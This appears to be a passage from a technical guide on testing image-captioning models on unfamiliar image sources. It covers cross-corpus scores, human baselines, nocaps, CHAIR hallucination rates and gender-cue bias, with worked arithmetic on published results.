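1. **Choose outside sources.** They should resemble the images on which people will use the captioner, and there should be more than one, since a single source may happen to be easy. COCO, Flickr30k and SBU all took their photographs from Flickr, so a change from one to another is a smaller step than the different names suggest.
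2. **Keep the task and the graders fixed.** The captioner gets the same instructions everywhere, and so do the people who write the reference captions. Human graders work best on a mixture of images from all sources, so that they do not become stricter or more lenient from one source to the next.
3. **Get a human baseline on each source.** One more person captions every test image under the same rules, and the graders or the scoring program treat that caption like the machine's.
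4. **Report the drop** together with the scores behind it.

Let $M$ be the captioner's score and $H$ the score of people's captions, at home and outside. A drop that allows for the difficulty of the images is

$$D = (M_{\text{home}} - M_{\text{outside}}) - (H_{\text{home}} - H_{\text{outside}})$$

Suppose graders accept 70 percent of a captioner's captions on home images and 40 percent on outside images. For captions written by people, they accept 90 and 80 percent. The captioner's raw drop is 30 points and people's is 10, so $D$ is 20 points. With 400 images from each source, the standard error of $D$ is about 4 points if the four percentages are independent. Subtraction works here because a percentage point of accepted captions means the same thing on both sources. For a score such as CIDEr, whose scale changes with the test set, the ratio $M/H$ is a better summary, though still a rough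 one.

Many published tests lack at least one of these parts, most often the human baseline.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Vinyals and colleagues tested their Show and Tell captioner on several corpora, using BLEU-1. On SBU, a version trained on COCO scored 16, and one trained on SBU scored 28. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, so the photographs' difficulty cannot explain the gap. The captions can, because the photographs' owners wrote them, and a captioner trained on SBU can learn the owners' phrasing even where it cannot know the names they mention. The COCO-trained version could describe a photograph well and still share few words with the owner's caption. The 12-point gap therefore reflects both poorer descriptions and a different style, and the BLEU scores alone cannot separate them.

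The captioner did better on sources whose captions resembled COCO's. On the two Flickr corpora, it scored about 10 points lower when trained on COCO than when trained on Flickr captions, although COCO is much larger. On 1,000 images from PASCAL, which has no captions for training, it scored 59 when trained on COCO and 53 when trained on Flickr30k, while people scored 69.

Vinyals and colleagues also had workers grade some of these captions from 1 to 4. The captioner averaged 2.72 on COCO and 2.45 on PASCAL, while human captions on Flickr8k averaged 3.89. By this measure, the captioner did only slightly worse on PASCAL than on COCO, and most of the gap between its captions and human ones was already present on COCO. This assumes that human captions would get similar grades on all three sources, which is plausible for everyday photographs, but nobody measured it.

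Newer systems still score much lower when they are trained on COCO and tested on Flickr30k, or the reverse. *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) and *SynC* (2025) each describe a small captioner trained on the captions from one dataset and images generated from those captions. Both papers report CIDEr scores on real photographs for all four combinations of training and test dataset.

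| System | Trained on | Tested on COCO | Tested on Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Entity-Faithful Repair* | COCO | 98.5 | 41.5 |
| *Entity-Faithful Repair* | Flickr30k | 49.9 | 56.8 |
| *SynC* | COCO | 119.8 | 60.3 |
| *SynC* | Flickr30k | 66.8 | 75.6 |

In the 2026 results, the COCO-trained captioner scores 58 percent lower on Flickr30k than on COCO, but only 27 percent lower than a captioner trained on Flickr30k, which scores 56.8 there. The Flickr30k-trained captioner shows the reverse pattern. Its score on COCO is only 12 percent below its own Flickr30k score, but 49 percent below the COCO-trained captioner's score on COCO. Someone could therefore make either captioner look better or worse by choosing which comparison to report.

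Under a simple assumption, the four scores can also give a single answer. Let $S_{CF}$ be the score of a captioner trained on COCO and tested on Flickr30k, and likewise for the other pairs. Assume that each score is the sum of three effects: how good the training corpus is, how easy the test corpus is, and a home advantage $h$ when the two are the same. The training and test effects then cancel in

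$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{CC} + S_{FF} - S_{CF} - S_{FC}\right)$$

This gives a home advantage of 32 CIDEr points for the 2026 captioner and 34 for the stronger one from *SynC*. The effects may not add up this way, because CIDEr's scale differs between corpora, but the estimate does not depend on which corpus is easier.

The artificial images help show where the advantage comes from. Each captioner trained on the captions from its home corpus without its photographs, so it could have learned the corpus's wording and choice of scenes but not the look of the photographs. *Entity-Faithful Repair* plots caption vectors, and the COCO captions are clearly separated from the Flickr30k ones. The paper attributes this to different linguistic styles, though some of the separation may also reflect different subjects, since Flickr30k has more people doing things.

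Photographs taken by blind people are a harder test. Gurari and colleagues ran three captioners that had each achieved the best results on COCO and compared them with versions trained on VizWiz-Captions, a dataset of these photographs.

| Captioner | Trained on COCO | Trained on VizWiz | Trained on COCO, then on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 18.9 | 49.7 | 48.2 |
| SGAE | 20.2 | 52.4 | 61.2 |
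| AoANet | 19.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 |

On VizWiz test images, the COCO-trained versions of the three captioners reached only 32 to 39 percent of the CIDEr-D scores of the VizWiz-trained versions. Caption length explains little of this gap. VizWiz captions average 13.0 words and COCO captions 11.3, and under CIDEr-D's length formula a difference of 1.7 words lowers the score by about 4 percent. Vocabulary probably matters more, since the two datasets share only 54.4 percent of their 3,000 most common words. Training on COCO before VizWiz helped one captioner and slightly hurt the other two, so about 23,000 VizWiz images were enough to replace most of what the captioners had learned from COCO.

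A captioner trained on the outside source is still a limited basis for comparison. Its score shows that at least that score is attainable, but people might score much higher.

### Why raw scores do not compare across corpora

In *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (2024), Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues tested one COCO-trained captioner on six datasets. One of them, TextCaps, consists of images that contain a lot of text.

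| Test corpus | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 89.1 | 0.812 |
| nocaps | 74.3 | 0.755 |
| Flickr30k | 55.8 | 0.804 |
| VizWiz-Captions | 40.6 | 0.706 |
| TextCaps | 33.7 | 0.717 |
| Conceptual Captions | 26.7 | 0.704 |

CIDEr falls by 37 percent from COCO to Flickr30k, while CLIPScore falls by 1 percent. From COCO to Conceptual Captions, CIDEr falls by 70 percent and CLIPScore by 13 percent. Whether nocaps or Flickr30k is harder depends on which score is used.

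CIDEr probably exaggerates the drop. COCO has five reference captions per image, nocaps has ten for scoring, and Conceptual Captions has one, the alt text from the web page. More references tend to raise the score, as the experiment with forty references for COCO showed. CIDEr's rarity weights also change with the test set, and alt text follows no common set of instructions. For these reasons, Agrawal and colleagues warn against comparing their nocaps scores directly with COCO scores.

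CLIPScore is a poor check on this captioner, even though it avoids the trouble with references by not using any. Moratelli and colleagues trained the captioner to score well on PAC-S, a metric closely related to CLIPScore, and gave it an image encoder from the CLIP family. The captioner and the scorer may therefore miss the same things. Percentages of CLIPScore are also hard to interpret, since a weak caption can still score far above zero.

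### Human ratings on COCO, MIT and Instagram images

Human graders can apply one standard to all images, without reference captions. Tran, He and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* to grade captions from a Microsoft system by Fang and colleagues, which human judges had ranked joint first in the 2015 COCO challenge. Three judges rated each caption on a four-point scale. An "excellent" caption contained all the important details, and a "good" one contained some of them and no errors. A "bad" caption might mislead or miss the point, and an "embarrassing" one was totally wrong or could upset the owner or subject of the picture.

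Tran and colleagues drew 1,000 images from COCO, 1,380 from Instagram, and 1,000 from the Adobe-MIT FiveK collection, which other researchers had assembled for work on photo retouching.

| Rating of the Microsoft system | COCO | MIT | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 40.6% | 17.8% | 12.0% |
| Good | 26.8% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| Bad | 28.8% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| Embarrassing | 3.8% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
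| Excellent or good | 67.4% | 36.3% | 25.4% |

With samples of this size, the standard error of each figure in the last row is at most 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain the drops. The style of the reference captions cannot explain them either, because the judges rated captions without comparing them to references. The ratings are therefore better evidence of a real loss of quality than the BLEU and CIDEr comparisons.

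The comparison has no human baseline. Many of the Instagram pictures were heavily filtered or abstract, and people might have found them hard to caption too. But this difficulty would explain the whole 42-point drop from COCO to Instagram only if the share of people's captions that the judges accepted also fell by 42 points, which seems unlikely. The captioner almost certainly got worse relative to people on Instagram, but the ratings are not enough to determine by how much.

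Tran and colleagues built a successor with a stronger vision model, which could also recognise 1,500 kinds of object from images found by search engines. Without a later rule that replaced doubtful captions with vaguer ones, the system produced excellent or good captions for 73.4 percent of COCO images, 44.9 percent of the MIT images and 31.5 percent of Instagram images. All three figures are higher than the older system's, but the drop from COCO to Instagram is still 42 percentage points. A captioner can therefore improve on both its home corpus and outside images without narrowing the gap between them.

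Tran and colleagues built the Instagram set by searching Bing for 100 popular accounts and keeping the top 100 images for each, so it represents pictures from celebrities' accounts better than those an ordinary user uploads.

### nocaps and its human baseline

Agrawal and colleagues built a human baseline into nocaps. They collected eleven captions per image, set one aside at random as the human baseline, and kept the other ten as references, so machine and human captions are scored against the same references.

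The nocaps benchmark groups its images by the objects in them. COCO has labels for 80 object classes, and its training captions mention 39 more, such as "table" and "tree", over 1,000 times each. In-domain images contain only objects from these 119 classes. Out-of-domain images contain only objects from 394 other classes, such as jellyfish, which COCO captions rarely or never mention. Near-domain images contain objects from both groups. The test split has 1,311 in-domain, 7,406 near-domain and 1,883 out-of-domain images.

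The table gives CIDEr scores for Up-Down, the captioner that mistook a dolphin's fin for a bird, and for a version of Up-Down with an object detector that supplies words for the caption.

| | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down, trained on COCO | 74.3 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Up-Down with detector | 76.0 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 73.1 |
| People | 80.6 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
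| Up-Down as a share of the human score | 92% | 67% | 33% | 64% |
| Up-Down with detector, as a share | 94% | 88% | 73% | 86% |

Up-Down's score falls from nearly the human score to a third of it as the objects become less familiar. The detector removes much of the gap but also lowers the captioner's score on COCO.

Subset scores are comparable only if the scoring program computes CIDEr's rarity weights once for the whole test set. If it does, the average of the subset scores, weighted by the number of images, equals the score for all images. Up-Down's three subset scores average 54.3, which matches its overall score. *SynC* reports nocaps validation scores of 65.7, 71.2 and 71.6 on the three subsets, and 72.7 on all the images together. An average cannot be higher than every number that goes into it, so the weights almost certainly changed between calculations. Those subset scores therefore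 do not show whether the captioner did better on familiar or unfamiliar objects.

The human score rises from 80.6 to 91.6 as the objects become more unusual. One likely reason is that CIDEr gives more weight to rare words, so captions score higher when nearly everyone uses a word like "jellyfish". Another likely reason is that the caption writers saw a list of objects, which would make them agree more on names. The rise has little effect on the main result. If the human score had stayed at 80.6, Up-Down's out-of-domain share of the human score would be 37 percent instead of 33.

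The list of names may have affected the captioner's own score more. Without it, more references would presumably have used general words such as "animal", and a captioner with a limited vocabulary would have matched them more often. The human baseline does not correct for this, because the people who wrote it also saw the list. It measures how well people do with help naming the objects, which a captioner working from the photograph alone does not get.

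Agrawal and colleagues argue that the list did not change how people wrote. They sorted the test images by visual similarity to COCO and divided them into tenths. On the most similar tenth, Up-Down scored 82.6 and people scored 77.8, so the model beat the human baseline, as it does on COCO. On the least similar tenth, Up-Down scored 28.7 and people scored 95.6. The result on the most similar tenth is good evidence that nocaps and COCO captions have a similar style when the images are similar. It is weaker evidence that the list had no effect on captions for objects such as jellyfish, because the list could matter only for objects that are hard to name, and people don't need it to name a cat or a book.

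The choice of metric has a larger effect than any of this. On SPICE, which has no rarity weights, Up-Down reaches 77, 70 and 57 percent of the human score on the three subsets, a much smaller decline than CIDEr's drop from 92 to 33 percent. On BLEU-4 it scores 19.2 over all images, against 19.5 for people. A tester who used BLEU-4 alone would have concluded that Up-Down, which mistakes rifles for baseball bats, was as good as a person. CIDEr may overstate the loss, since a missing name lowers the score so much, but the name may well matter most to a user who needs to know what is in the picture.

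Besides containing unfamiliar objects, nocaps images tend to show more classes of object than COCO images. Agrawal and colleagues left out every image with only one class and kept every image with more than six. Almost 22 percent of nocaps images have more than six classes, compared with fewer than 10 percent in COCO, where a fifth of the images have only one. On COCO's validation images, Up-Down's CIDEr score of 116.2 is 136 percent of the score that people got on COCO's test images. On the in-domain validation images of nocaps, its score is 93 percent of the human score. The captioner therefore lost its lead over people even on images without new objects. The size of this loss is uncertain because the two datasets have different numbers of reference captions, but a report that used the in-domain score as its baseline would leave the loss out.

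### Leaving out one source at a time

A captioner trained on several corpora needs a different test, because any of the corpora could serve as the unfamiliar source. In *Crossing the Gap* (2023), Ren, Mao and colleagues used COCO, VizWiz-Captions, Flickr30k, a corpus of bird photographs and one of flower photographs. They trained on four, tested on the fifth and repeated this until each had been the test set once. Rotating the test set prevents researchers from choosing a single convenient one, and it shows whether a new training method helps on every source tested or only one.

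Their own method trains a captioner to represent images with similar captions similarly, even when the images come from different corpora. The method had a higher CIDEr score than four other methods on all five sources. The table gives its results next to those of Up-Down.

| Source left out of training | Up-Down, CIDEr | New method, CIDEr | New method, SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 38.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
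| Flickr30k | 36.0 | 53.5 | 17.0 |
| VizWiz-Captions | 13.8 | 21.3 | 6.1 |
| Flowers | 9.0 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| Birds | 3.7 | 9.6 | 15.7 |

Bird photographs are by far the hardest source by CIDEr. By SPICE they are nearly as easy as COCO, and VizWiz is the hardest. CIDEr's rarity weights probably account for much of this disagreement. CIDEr gives almost no weight to "bird" here, as it would to "dog" in a test set of dog photographs, while SPICE still counts it as a correct object. The references also describe plumage in detail. For one photograph, the new method produced "a small yellow bird is sitting on a rock", while the references mention black wings, wing bars and an orange bill. The caption would serve most people well but would be of little use to a birdwatcher.

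The main results don't include scores for human captions or for a captioner trained on the left-out source. They can therefore rank the methods on unfamiliar sources, but they don't show how much of the 9.6 on birds is due to the change of source and how much to the difficulty of the test.

Ren and colleagues also varied the number of training sources and concluded that more sources help. With COCO as the outside source, their method scored 24.1 after training on VizWiz and birds. Adding Flickr30k raised the score to 51.9, and then adding flowers raised it only to 53.2. Nearly all the gain came from Flickr30k, the only one of these corpora that closely resembles COCO. To measure how well a captioner performs on an unfamiliar source, a tester should therefore also leave corpora that resemble that source out of the training data.

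Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *VolDoGer*, object to the design of Ren and colleagues on similar grounds. They argue that COCO and Flickr30k overlap too much and that all the images are photographs. They tried to keep the scenes the same and change only the style. GPT-4o described sports photographs from COCO, and an image generator used the descriptions to redraw them as cartoons, pencil drawings and oil paintings. GPT-4o then checked that each new picture kept the essential content, and reworded the original captions to match. A captioner trained on the photographs scored 44.7 BLEU on photographs, 21.3 on cartoons, 16.8 on pencil drawings and 13.0 on oil paintings.

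Part of that drop comes from the wording of the captions rather than the style of the pictures. The photographs kept their human-written captions, while the drawings had captions worded by GPT-4o, so the captioner would have matched fewer phrases even if it had recognised everything. On BARTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts, the same captioner did slightly better on pencil drawings than on photographs. An easy control would have been to have GPT-4o reword the photographs' captions too, then score the captioner on the photographs again using those captions. This would have shown how much the wording alone lowers the score.

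## Finding out why the score fell

A captioner that calls a shotgun a baseball bat may never have learned to recognise a shotgun, or it may have produced the phrase that most often follows "a man holding a" in its training captions. Both faults lower the score, but they need different fixes. The score can also fall even if the captioner has no fault, because people may describe the new images in different words.

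Torralba and Efros sorted the biases of image collections into four types, and each has a counterpart in captioning.

- **Selection bias** is a preference for certain kinds of image. COCO's searches by object category, for example, left captioners few dolphins to learn from.
- **Capture bias** comes from photographers' habits. In a Google image search for "mug", nearly all the handles point to the right. A captioner trained on sharp, centred photographs may fail on a blind person's blurred picture of a packet.
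- **Label bias** arises when people give the same thing different names, such as "grass" and "lawn", or "red panda" and "brown rodent".
- **Negative set bias** concerns the images that do not contain the object. If every boat in a corpus is on water and few pictures show empty water, a captioner can learn to produce "boat" whenever there is water.

Torralba and Efros thought negative set bias got the least attention, and they designed an experiment to measure it. For each of six collections, they trained one detector to find cars and another to find people. They tested each detector twice on cars or people from its own collection. In one test, the 20,000 negative examples came from that collection too, and in the other they came from all six combined. The table gives average precision.

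| Detector and negatives | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, own negatives | 67.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 97.7 | 74.5 |
| Cars, mixed negatives | 53.8 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 65.2 | 97.7 | 70.0 |
| People, own negatives | 67.4 | 68.6 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 100 | 76.7 |
| People, mixed negatives | 52.2 | 58.0 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 100 | 71.5 |

The SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL detectors lost between 15 and 22 percent of their scores. The cars and people were the same in both tests, so the loss must come from false alarms on things the detectors had not learned to reject from their own collections. ImageNet's detectors did slightly better on the mixture, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's own negatives. Caltech-101's scores didn't change, because its cars are so easy to pick out that the negatives hardly matter. This doesn't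 make it a good collection, since its car classifier had the largest drop of all on other collections' images.

### One test for each cause

A tester can check each suspected cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording in the references | Collect new references for the outside images under the home corpus's instructions | The same machine captions score higher |
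| Unfamiliar framing or poor image quality | Crop or blur home images and keep their references | The home score falls by a similar amount |
| Unknown objects | Give the captioner the true names of the objects | The score recovers |
| Unseen combinations | Remove a pair of words from the training captions but keep each word | The captioner no longer produces the pair |
| Copied sentences | Compare images that are close to the training images with images that are not | The score falls as steeply as that of a system that only copies |
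| Wrong cues | Count mentions of an object in typical scenes from which it is missing | The captioner mentions it more often there than in other scenes |

Wording is the best place to start, because several of the other tests use the same reference captions.

### Different wording

In *What's in a Caption?*, Chan, Myers and colleagues studied how varied the descriptions are in COCO and three video corpora. COCO's captions contain 35,341 different words, but 824 of them make up 90 percent of the text. By one estimate, a ten-word COCO caption involves only about 3.5 real choices, because the preceding words determine the rest. The figure for Wikipedia text is 3.7, so by this measure captions are only slightly more predictable than ordinary prose, although Chan and colleagues call the COCO figure surprisingly low.

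More usefully, Chan and colleagues found that the more the references for a single image or video differed in meaning, the lower a held-out human caption scored against the others on BLEU-4. Machine captions' scores drop less, and they suspect this is because models learn to imitate a narrow group of typical descriptions.

A change in how much human captions vary can therefore look like a change in the captioner's quality. In the earlier example of the dog photograph, 60 percent of people wrote "dog", 20 percent "puppy" and 20 percent "corgi". Suppose the people who caption the outside corpus split 40, 30 and 30 percent instead. A captioner that always outputs "dog" now matches a random reference 40 percent of the time, down from 60, although its answer is as correct as before. The match rate between two people falls from 44 to 34 percent. Subtracting this human drop of 10 points from the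 captioner's drop of 20 leaves 10 points that are not due to worse recognition.

So a human baseline removes only part of the effect of wording. Collecting new references written under the home corpus's instructions removes more, and having people rate the captions without references avoids the problem.

### Unknown objects

Agrawal and colleagues tested directly for missing names. Their detector normally predicts which objects are in a *nocaps* image, and the captioning program must use at least two of up to three suggested names. For this test, they replaced the predictions with the true labels from Open Images. The table shows how the score on out-of-domain validation images rose as they added each kind of help.

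| Version of Up-Down | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on COCO alone | 31.3 | 8.3 |
| With names from the detector | 66.4 | 9.7 |
| With a pretrained language model as well | 71.7 | 9.9 |
| With true names in place of the detector's | 86.7 | 10.6 |
| People | 95.7 | 14.0 |

The plain captioner scores 64.4 CIDEr points below people. The detector's names close 35.1 points of that gap, the language model closes 5.3, and the correct names close another 15.0, which leaves 9.0. Measured by CIDEr, the captioner has trouble with unfamiliar objects mostly because it lacks their names.

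On SPICE, however, all the help together closes only 2.3 points of the 5.7-point gap between the captioner and people. SPICE also counts attributes and relations, which a list of names doesn't supply. Even with the true labels, the captioner still called the shotgun a "baseball rifle" and wrote "A whale dolphin swimming in the ocean on the ocean."

Some of the remaining shortfall has little to do with new objects, since about half of it also appears when the objects are familiar. With true labels, the captioner scores 3.4 SPICE points below people on out-of-domain images and 1.7 points below them on in-domain images. The shortfall also depends on the captioner. Neural Baby Talk, which writes a sentence with gaps and fills them with detected objects, reached only 76.9 CIDEr on out-of-domain images with the true labels.

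Correct names added 15 points, but a better detector would probably add less elsewhere, because the people who wrote the *nocaps* references had seen the same labels.

### Familiar words in new combinations

A captioner can learn "red" and "bus" and still fail to describe a red bus. Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, chose 24 such pairs, including "black cat", "small plane" and "man" with "eat". They removed every image with a caption containing the pair from COCO's training data, but kept other images whose captions used either word. They then tested captioners on images with at least one human-written caption that contained the pair.

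Each captioner produced five captions per image. Nikolaus and colleagues measured the share of images for which at least one of the five contained the pair, with the adjective or verb grammatically attached to the right noun.

| Up-Down | Images with the pair in a caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 33.3% | 105.3 |
| Trained without the pairs | 6.5% | 98.1 |

The first figure is low because people don't mention the pair very often either. On images where at least one of the five references contained the pair, an average of only 1.57 did. When all five contained it, the fully trained captioner produced it 75.2 percent of the time.

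Removing the pairs cut their use by four fifths, but CIDEr fell by only 7 percent because the captions were still accurate and shared most of their words with the references. For example, a captioner described a small plane as a white and green airplane, and a man eating as a man sitting with a plate of food. A tester who looked only at CIDEr would miss that the captioner had almost stopped using the pairs.

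The score also depends on the kind of word. With the pairs left out of training, Up-Down scored 10.9 percent for the colours of inanimate objects but 0 percent for their sizes. With full training, it scored 33.3 percent for those sizes. Nikolaus and colleagues doubt that it had learned what "big" means even then, because people often describe trucks as big and a captioner can simply learn that the two words occur together.

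### Copied sentences

The captioner of Vinyals and colleagues repeated 80 percent of its sentences from its training captions. To judge that figure, a tester needs to know how often people's captions match training captions by chance. *Language Models for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) reports that 4.8 percent of human captions for COCO test images also occurred in the training set.

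A copied caption is not a fault if it fits the image. In *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) tested how well copying alone could work by building a captioner that only reuses training captions. It finds the training images most similar to the test image, usually between 50 and 200 of them, and pools their captions. It then picks the caption that is most similar, on average, to a large group of the others, which gives a sentence that would suit many similar pictures.

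On the hidden test set of COCO, the main benchmark, the nearest-neighbour captioner scored 0.886 on CIDEr even though it could not write new sentences. That was above the human captions' 0.854 and second only to a Microsoft captioner by Fang and colleagues. Human judges were less impressed, as the last column of the next table shows. The table compares this captioner with a recurrent network similar to Show and Tell and with the system by Fang and colleagues, which detects likely words and then arranges them in a sentence. The middle columns give BLEU scores for the fifth of test images most similar to the training images and the fifth least similar.

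| System | Captions already in the training set | BLEU, all images | BLEU, most similar fifth | BLEU, least similar fifth | Judged as good as a human caption or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100% | 26.0 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 27.6% |
| Recurrent network | 60.3% | 25.7 | 32.0 | 18.8 | 29.0% |
| Fang and colleagues | 30.0% | 25.7 | 29.9 | 20.9 | 34.0% |

The recurrent network and the system by Fang and colleagues have the same overall score, but the recurrent network's score falls more on unfamiliar images. From the most similar fifth of images to the least similar, it loses 41 percent of its score, almost as much as the system that only copies (45 percent). The system by Fang and colleagues loses 30 percent. Harder images may cause part of each loss, but all three systems were tested on the same images, so the differences between their losses come from the systems.

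This test can give an early warning without an outside corpus. It requires the home test set, access to the training images, and a nearest-neighbour captioner for comparison. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether a loss of 41 percent is large.

Chan and colleagues estimated how many training sentences a system would need to copy from to match the best models' BLEU-4 scores, if it always chose the most suitable sentence. Fewer than 200 were enough for each of two video corpora. No real system chooses perfectly, but the estimate shows that a high score on these benchmarks requires little new writing.

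### Objects that are not there

Captioners also name things that the picture does not contain. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

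The program uses a list of synonyms to find words that refer to COCO's 80 object classes. An object counts as invented if it appears neither in COCO's object labels for the image nor in any of the five reference captions. Both sources are necessary because people leave out many objects in their captions, and the labels include "dining table" but not the coffee tables that people also call tables.

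Neural Baby Talk's caption for a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone included the phrase "sitting on a bench", but the photograph has no bench. The bench is one of three objects in the caption, so the caption's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33. It scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while another model's correct caption, which didn't mention a bench, scored 0.54.

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested captioners on a version of COCO whose training, validation and test captions share no pairs of objects. The table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object.

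| Captioner | Standard split | Standard split, after further training to raise CIDEr | Split with new object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC (one vector for the whole image) | 15.4 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Att2In (can focus on parts of the image) | 10.8 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| TopDown (a later design with the same ability) | 8.4 | 13.6 | 11.3 |

New pairings raised the share of captions with an invented object for all three models. Training to raise CIDEr increased TopDown's share more than the new pairings did. Its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but its share of captions with an invented object rose by more than half. Neural Baby Talk's share appeared to fall on the new pairs, from 7.4 to 6.2 percent, but its object detector had already trained on images from that test set, so the comparison is unfair.

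A captioning model may name an object that isn't there because it misread the image or because the word is likely to follow the preceding words. To separate these causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioner described an image as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", so the error came from the preceding words.

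Captioners that invented more objects tended to make errors like the language model's, while those that invented fewer made errors like the image model's. The most commonly invented object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting" or "top". An invented object can also lead to other mistakes. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked TopDown from producing one, the words that followed changed 47.3 percent of the time.

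CHAIR suits a COCO-trained captioner on outside images better than its short list of objects suggests, because such a captioner tends to mistake new things for COCO objects. For example, CHAIR would catch the error in captioning the shotgun as a baseball bat. A captioner with a wider vocabulary could invent a jellyfish, which CHAIR would miss because jellyfish aren't on its list, so testing that captioner requires a longer list and images with matching labels.

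### Gender guessed from the scene

Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Women Also Snowboard*, studied a single wrong cue in detail. They selected COCO images whose captions mentioned a man or a woman but not both, with about three men for every woman. They then trained Show and Tell further on these images. It used the wrong gender for 34.1 percent of the women and 4.2 percent of the men. (The labels are the words that captioners on Mechanical Turk chose. Nobody asked the people in the photographs.)

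The captioner was wrong 12.8 percent of the time on the whole test set and 19.3 percent of the time on a second test set with equal numbers of men and women. The error rates for the two groups, 34.1 and 4.2 percent, average 19.2 percent, so the new mix of people explains almost all of the increase. The captioner did no worse on women or on men than before. A tester who splits the results into groups before looking for a cause can recognise this kind of drop in score at once.

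The objects around a person influenced whether the captioner wrote "man" or "woman". In the human captions, 40 percent of the people with motorcycles were men, compared with 81 percent in the captioner's output. Hendricks and colleagues also covered small squares of the image one at a time to find the square that most affected the choice of word. For the ordinary captioner, that square was on the person in only 42.8 percent of cases, compared with 21.3 percent for a square picked at random. Some of its correct answers therefore depended on the surroundings rather than the person, and could become wrong in a different setting.

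Hendricks and colleagues first showed the captioner equal numbers of men and women during training. This made almost no difference, and the captioner still gave 33.8 percent of women the wrong gender. They then built Equalizer, which also trains on copies of the images in which a flat patch of colour hides the person. It is penalised unless it gives "man" and "woman" equal probability on those copies, and rewarded for choosing clearly between the two words when the person is visible. The error rate for women fell to 13.0 percent.

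Some of this gain came from Equalizer naming gender less often. It used a neutral word such as "person", or no gendered word, for 36.4 percent of the men, up from 20.7 percent, and it identified fewer men correctly than before. "Person" works well for many uses, but a tester should report such answers separately.

### Is the data or the method at fault?

Torralba and Efros set out both sides of this dispute. One could argue that the datasets are adequate and the learning methods are poor, since people grow up in limited, peculiar surroundings and their vision still works in new places. On the other hand, if every car in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable method will learn that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car.

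Both arguments can be right about different cases, as the boat example shows. Suppose a corpus has $n$ pictures of water, and a share $\varepsilon$ of them contain no boat. A captioner that mentions a boat whenever there is water makes $\varepsilon n$ mistakes in training, while one that recognises boats makes none. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the training data give no reason to prefer either rule, and only new images or outside knowledge can help. If $\varepsilon$ is small but not zero, the pictures without boats are evidence for the second rule, and a better method could make more use of them.

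Missing data mostly explains the *nocaps* results, since the score rose when another source supplied the names. The failure on unseen word pairs has a different cause. Nikolaus and colleagues used the same reduced data to train a second kind of model, which ranks existing captions by how well they fit an image instead of writing new ones. Its top five choices included a caption with the right pair for 46.3 percent of the images, compared with 47.0 percent when it was trained on all the data. The reduced corpus therefore contained enough information to recognise the new combinations, but the captioner failed to produce them because it favours probable word sequences.

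Choosing a caption is easier than writing one, so the ranking result alone doesn't prove that a captioner could do as well. Nikolaus and colleagues then built one model that writes several captions and ranks them against the image. With no new data, it produced the missing pairs for 13.2 percent of images, twice the earlier rate but still far below the 33.3 percent that Up-Down reached with full training. CIDEr fell from 97.0 to 92.7 when they added the ranking step, so a developer who chose systems by CIDEr would have rejected the improvement.

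The gender results also suggest that the method is at fault, because Equalizer's new training objective worked and balancing the data did not. But Equalizer needed outlines of the people in each training image, which gave it extra information about where to look. Also, balancing men and women overall does not balance them within every kind of scene. Hendricks and colleagues note that doing so would require balancing every combination of words, which they consider infeasible.

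The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because someone who learns the word "car" from racing cars has already seen thousands of other objects from the front, the side and behind. A captioner trained on COCO may have much less visual experience to draw on, so the difference between them is partly one of data. In practice, the method and the data can both be at fault. A tester can check which repair works. If a new method succeeds on the same images, the method was at fault, and if only new images help, the data were.

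### Current multimodal models

Captioning models have continued to hallucinate objects since 2018. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) both use CHAIR on models that can write long descriptions. The 2026 paper aims to rebalance vision and language to remedy the same kind of fault that Rohrbach and colleagues found, with language overriding the image.

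Its test asks the model to describe the image in detail and allows up to 512 tokens. Rates from such a test are not comparable with those from 2018. If each mention of an object has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a description with $m$ mentions contains at least one invented object with probability

$$1 - 0.95^m$$

This is 10 percent for two mentions and 54 percent for fifteen, so a model can score much worse on $\text{CHAIR}_s$ only because it mentions more objects. A model can also score better by mentioning very few, so the 2025 paper also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

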